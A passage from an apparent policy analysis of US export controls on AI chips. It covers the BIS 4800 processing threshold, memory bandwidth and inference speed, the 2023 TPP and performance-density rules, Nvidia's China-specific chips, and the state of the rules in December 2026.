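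Later analysts disagree. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that improved algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing gray market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. CSIS credits DeepSeek with technical breakthroughs as well as skillful use of known methods. But McGuire points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that software has made hardware controls futile.

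### Why memory limits the generation of text

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read from memory all the parameters the model uses. This is why the RTX 4090 can generate text for one user only half as fast as the A100. At 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes and the chip uses it for two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so generating text for one user requires about one operation per byte read.

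An A100 can perform 153 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but generating text one token at a time requires only about one operation per byte, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can read each parameter once and use it for thousands of tokens.

The table gives the maximum rate at which each of five chips could generate text for one user with a 16 GB model if the chip did nothing but read the model's parameters at full speed.

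| Chip | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 16-bit operations per byte read | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 900 | 139 | 56 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 153 | 127 |
| L40S | 5,864 | 864 | 419 | 54 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 3,350 | 295 | 209 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 37 | 250 |

The processing score is a very poor guide to how fast a chip generates text. The L40S has two and a half times the H20's score but generates text at about a fifth of the speed. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's score but generates text 20 percent faster, which matches the inference advantage that IFP cites.

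Companies that serve many users can make better use of the arithmetic units. If an H100 generates the next token for 100 users at once, it reads each parameter once and uses it 100 times. At around 300 users, arithmetic replaces memory as the limit, and the H100's higher score starts to matter. The H20 reaches that point at about 37 users. But the chip also has to store and read separate intermediate results for each conversation. These grow with the length of the text, and serving more users at once does not reduce them, so long conversations and long chains of reasoning can remain limited by memory even on a busy server.

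In 2022, BIS could reasonably treat inference as less important than training for developing advanced models. Since then, the two have become harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, but it is also part of training. Developers also use models to generate training data, and newer models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer.

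Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated in February 2024 that inference made up 40 percent of the use of the company's chips, up from 10 percent six or seven years earlier. IFP cites a forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much computing power as training by 2026. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that this shift makes China's fragmented computing infrastructure more valuable. Separate data centers can each serve users or generate attempts without the constant exchange of data that a large training run requires.

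The processing score still matters for the initial training on huge amounts of text, where the H20 is weak. But the score omits memory bandwidth, and the best remedy is a separate limit on it, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later adopted in some of its rules. In 2006, BIS reported the objection that such measures would require proprietary data, among others. This objection hardly applies to AI accelerators, because manufacturers advertise their memory bandwidth.

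### A fixed number and faster chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential growth curves to data on 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, memory size every 3.29 years, and memory bandwidth every 3.41 years. At these rates, arithmetic speed grows about 11-fold in five years, but memory bandwidth grows less than threefold.

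Nvidia's leading chips have moved away from the 4800 threshold at about that pace:

| Chip | Year | Highest score | Multiple of 4800 | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,830 | 3.3 | 3,350 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 7.5 | about 8,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 56,000 | 11.7 | about 8,000 |

If the trend continued until 2030, the best chip would score about 130 times the threshold. But the scores exaggerate the growth in training ability. The B300 reaches 56,000 only with 4-bit numbers, which are mainly useful for inference. At 8 bits it scores 36,000, no more than the B200. The long-term trend also includes a large gain in 16-bit speed from the introduction of tensor cores in 2017, and Nvidia may not be able to repeat that gain.

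Supporters of a fixed threshold see the growing gap as the purpose of the policy. McGuire reports that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. To keep up, a developer whose chips improve at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found needs about 2.6 times as much chip time each year, or 17 times as much after three years. A developer limited to the same chip needs 74 times as much over the same period. Combining weaker chips therefore costs more every year that the threshold stays in place.

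This works only if the buyer can't get better chips elsewhere. McGuire estimates that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He attributes Huawei's difficulties largely to controls on chipmaking equipment, so the growing gap is not evidence that 4800 was the right threshold.

The 2022 rule exempted chips with slow links, so it left a smaller gap between exportable chips and the best ones than a processing limit of 4800 alone would have. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip allowed under the 2022 criteria, which had the H100's processing score rather than the A100's, would have trailed the B300 by a factor of only 3.54.

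The opposing view is that a fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary products and loses its justification. This happened repeatedly with the older computer controls. In a Federal Register rule (2000), the administration raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS because computers of that speed were so widely available that a lower limit was no longer "realistic and enforceable". It also dropped the separate limits for civilian and military buyers because improved processors sold worldwide had made the distinction meaningless.

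More gaming cards could also pass the 4800 threshold as they get faster. The RTX 4090 already exceeded it in 2022, and the cheaper RTX 4080 scored 3,118. Even if gaming cards took three years to double in speed, a card in the RTX 4080's class would pass 4800 in less than two years. The transfer condition would have exempted such cards from the license requirement, but without it the rule would have covered more consumer products with each generation.

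The supercomputer limit has the same problem. If TF32 counts, it takes about 400 H100s or 1,280 A100s to reach 200 petaflops. Dongarra (2026) describes a machine whose cabinets each peak at about 30.9 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so four cabinets exceed the 100-petaflop limit.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that export controls can preserve a technological gap for long. They cite Britain's restrictions on textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which did not stop rival industries in Europe and the United States from acquiring the technology. Advanced chips may be harder to copy because only a few companies can make them or the equipment to produce them.

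*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also cites this concentrated supply chain as a good reason to regulate computing power. But it lists progress in hardware and algorithms among the limits of such regulation, and recommends that governments periodically review which technologies they control. After a review, officials could keep the threshold at 4800 for data-center chips and exempt consumer products, which would preserve the growing gap in large-scale training without requiring a license for every fast graphics card.

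## What BIS kept and replaced in later rules

BIS rewrote the test in October 2023 because it had learned of chips that fell outside the test but had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it covered. It cited public reporting, comments on the 2022 rule and US intelligence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS did not name the chips in that passage, but an official confirmed in a call with reporters that the revision would restrict Nvidia's A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*.

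BIS also disclosed that it had received fewer license applications in the 2022 rule's first year than the 1,700 it had expected, though it gave no exact number. One likely reason is that Chinese buyers could get the A800 and H800 without a license. The presumption of denial must also have discouraged some sellers from applying.

### What commenters asked for

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics. Six topics concerned 3A090, mostly requests for help with the calculation, such as complaints that "operations" was undefined. BIS's summary of those six topics doesn't mention the possibility that a manufacturer could escape the control by slowing a chip's links, even though Nvidia confirmed the A800 while the comment period was open.

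One commenter could not tell whether 3A090's threshold of 4800 or the older computer limit of 29 weighted teraflops applied to exports to China. BIS replied that the two limits covered different products. The 3A090 score measures a single chip, while the older limit uses adjusted peak performance, which adds up several chips. A product can exceed both. Another commenter objected that a single controlled chip was enough to bring a whole computer under 4A090. BIS kept that provision because exporters could otherwise avoid the chip control by building the chip into a larger product.

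Others questioned the policy itself. One argued that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China. BIS agreed that this might be true of some weapons, but said advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used to design other weapons.

Several commenters wanted BIS to consult industry before issuing such rules. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical committees but had to act quickly, because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. After issuing the rule, it worked "extensively" with the committees on new parameters. The haste may partly explain why the 2022 definitions were so loose.

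### The new test

BIS kept the processing threshold and replaced most of what surrounded it:

| | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing threshold | 4800 | 4800, now called total processing performance (TPP) |
| Operations in a multiply-accumulate | Not stated | Two |
| Bit length | Longest input or output | Longest input to the multiplication |
| Matrices | Dense | Dense |
| Transfer rate | 600 GB/s or more | No condition |
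| Chip area | Not considered | Performance density |
| What triggers the strictest control | Both thresholds together | TPP of 4800, or a lower TPP with high density |

The new formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulates a chip can perform per second. The A100 performs 156 trillion at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. BIS also removed the separate paragraph for analog chips and the 2N−1 counting rule. It kept its original example of speeds that reach 4800, which supports the view that BIS meant the shorter bit length from the start.

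Dropping the transfer condition was enough to restrict the A800 and H800, because their TPPs of 4,992 and 15,830 exceed 4,800 regardless of density. Export Compliance Daily instead attributes the restriction to the new density threshold.

BIS did keep the transfer rate in the lower-tier entry, 3A991.p, where the limit is still 150 GB/s. BIS may have meant this entry when it told a commenter that it was keeping the parameter, although its reply referred to 3A090. The revised notes to 3A991.p still do not explain how to calculate the rate.

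BIS remained interested in limiting communication between chips, but at the boundary of a group rather than at each chip. It asked the public about exempting products in which a group of up to, for example, 256 accelerators could exchange data freely with each other but could not communicate with the outside at more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. If two such groups each trained a copy of a 10-billion-parameter model and averaged their 20 GB of gradients, each group would have to send at least 20 GB per training step, which would take at least 20 seconds. Such a limit would barely affect small jobs but would make very large ones impractical. The 2022 threshold instead led Nvidia to slow the links inside each server, which reduced the A800's performance only slightly.

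### How performance density works

Under a processing threshold without a transfer condition, a manufacturer could divide a powerful design into several smaller chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, and customers could link them together. An H100 has a TPP of 15,830 and an area of 814 square millimeters. A chip a quarter of that size would have a TPP of about 3,960, and four of them would match the H100's arithmetic speed.

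The H100's performance density, or TPP per square millimeter, is 15,830 ÷ 814 = 19.4, and a quarter of an H100 has the same density because its TPP and area shrink together. BIS combined the two measures for data-center chips as follows:

| TPP | Strictest control (3A090.a) | Lighter control (3A090.b) |
|---|---|---|
| 4800 or more | At any density | – |
| 2400 to below 4800 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density from 1.6 to below 5.92 |
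| 1600 to below 2400 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| Below 1600 | None | None |

The quarter-size H100 falls under the strictest control. To avoid 3A090 altogether, the manufacturer would have to split the design into pieces with a TPP below 1600, and a customer would need ten pieces to replace one H100. An official told reporters that BIS wanted to prevent such "chiplet workarounds" (a chiplet is a small die that designers combine with others).

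BIS did not explain why it chose 5.92, but the limit again appears to be based on the A100. Krashinsky and Giroux give that chip's area as 826 square millimeters, so its density is 6.04, just 2 percent above the limit.

The area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in advanced chips, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older technology. BIS also indicated, by referring to "logic dies" in the plural, that several dies in one package can count as a single circuit. That reading fits its earlier treatment of AMD's two-die chips.

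A manufacturer can still lower a chip's density by switching off part of a large die, because the calculation includes the unused area. The H20 appears to be such a chip. If its die is the same size as the H100's, its TPP of 2,368 gives a density of 2.9. The H20 therefore falls just below the limits of 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a license under the 2023 version of 3A090. Since the rule no longer limited transfer rate, Nvidia gave the H20 the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth as the H100, more than twice what the H800 had.

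### The RTX 4090 and its Chinese version

The 2022 test used only technical criteria, but the 2023 exemption for chips with a TPP below 4,800 also depended on whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centers. Without this exemption, the density limits would have covered many gaming cards. The RTX 4080, for example, has a TPP of 3,118 on a die of about 379 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 8.2.

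Exporters could use a new license exception for chips with a TPP of 4800 or more made for markets other than data centers, and for data-center chips under the lighter control. They had to notify BIS before the first shipment to China, and government agencies had 25 days to object. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year.

The table applies the 2023 rule to the A800 and to four products that use Nvidia's AD102 chip, which has an area of about 609 square millimeters.

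| Product | TPP | Density | Requirement for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | License, presumption of denial |
| L40S | 5,864 | 9.6 | License, presumption of denial |
| L40 | about 2,900 | 4.8 | Notification |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Notification |
| RTX 4090 D | about 4,710 | 7.7 | None under 3A090 |

The same chip design could be subject to very different restrictions depending on how Nvidia configured and sold it. BIS recognized that the exemption was imprecise and asked for comments on how to define chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers.

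Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 D for China in December 2023. It has 114 active processor blocks instead of the RTX 4090's 128, at the same advertised clock speed. This lowers the TPP from 5,285 to about 4,710, which is 2 percent below the threshold. Nvidia could have kept 116 blocks and stayed below the threshold, with a TPP of about 4,790.

The memory stayed the same, so the RTX 4090 D should generate text for a single user about as fast as the original card.

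Manufacturers will design chips just under the limit whether a rule uses one number or two, but the amount of performance they lose can differ greatly. Nvidia cut the RTX 4090's peak arithmetic speed by 11 percent, because the card was about 10 percent above the threshold of 4800. Getting an H100 below that threshold would have required a cut of about 70 percent, whereas the 2022 rule only required Nvidia to slow the chip's links.

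### Chip factories and the score

The score is also hard for contract manufacturers to use. A company such as TSMC receives a chip's physical layout from the designer and may not know how fast the finished chip will run. In 2023, BIS gave these companies a simpler warning sign, which applies when a Chinese customer's product contains more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in AI accelerators. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors and this type of memory.

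BIS later told manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips fell under 3A090.a unless they could establish otherwise. In November 2026 it narrowed the ways some designers could overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The 2022 rule relied much more on the designer's own figures, as the dispute over Biren's link count showed.

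### Where the measure stands in December 2026

Total processing performance (TPP) remains the basic unit of US chip controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now uses it to measure groups of chips as well as single ones. In January 2025, BIS used TPP to set national allocations in its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

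The threshold for the strictest license requirement is still a TPP of 4,800, but since January 2026 chips above it no longer always face a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips going to China with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, subject to further conditions. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,830 (the same as the H100's) and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The B200 exceeds both limits.

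This policy also uses two thresholds, but it combines them more safely. A chip must be below both to get the more lenient review, whereas in 2022 being below either was enough to escape the control.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that proposed policy changes could reduce the performance gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one available to China from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. These factors match the B300's TPP of 56,000 divided by the TPPs of the H20 and the H200, respectively. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so allowing the H200 would return the TPP gap to what the 2022 criteria would have left. Both factors are based on the B300's 4-bit speed, and at 8 bits they would be about 15 and 2.3.

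The November 2026 rule addresses rented computing power. A commenter had warned BIS about this gap after the 2022 rule, and BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering how to respond. The new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

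BIS requires a license for covered chips if the seller knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster says the total can include several data centers if their operators network them to work as one. Data centers that already exceed this threshold have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license.

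Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had about 32 million. Because the limit applies to the chips' combined TPP, it restricts combining weaker chips, which the 2022 entry did not. But the total still uses each chip's highest score across number formats. If BIS calculates it in the usual way, about 214 B300s reach the limit because of their 4-bit speed. It would take 333 if only 8-bit and longer formats counted.
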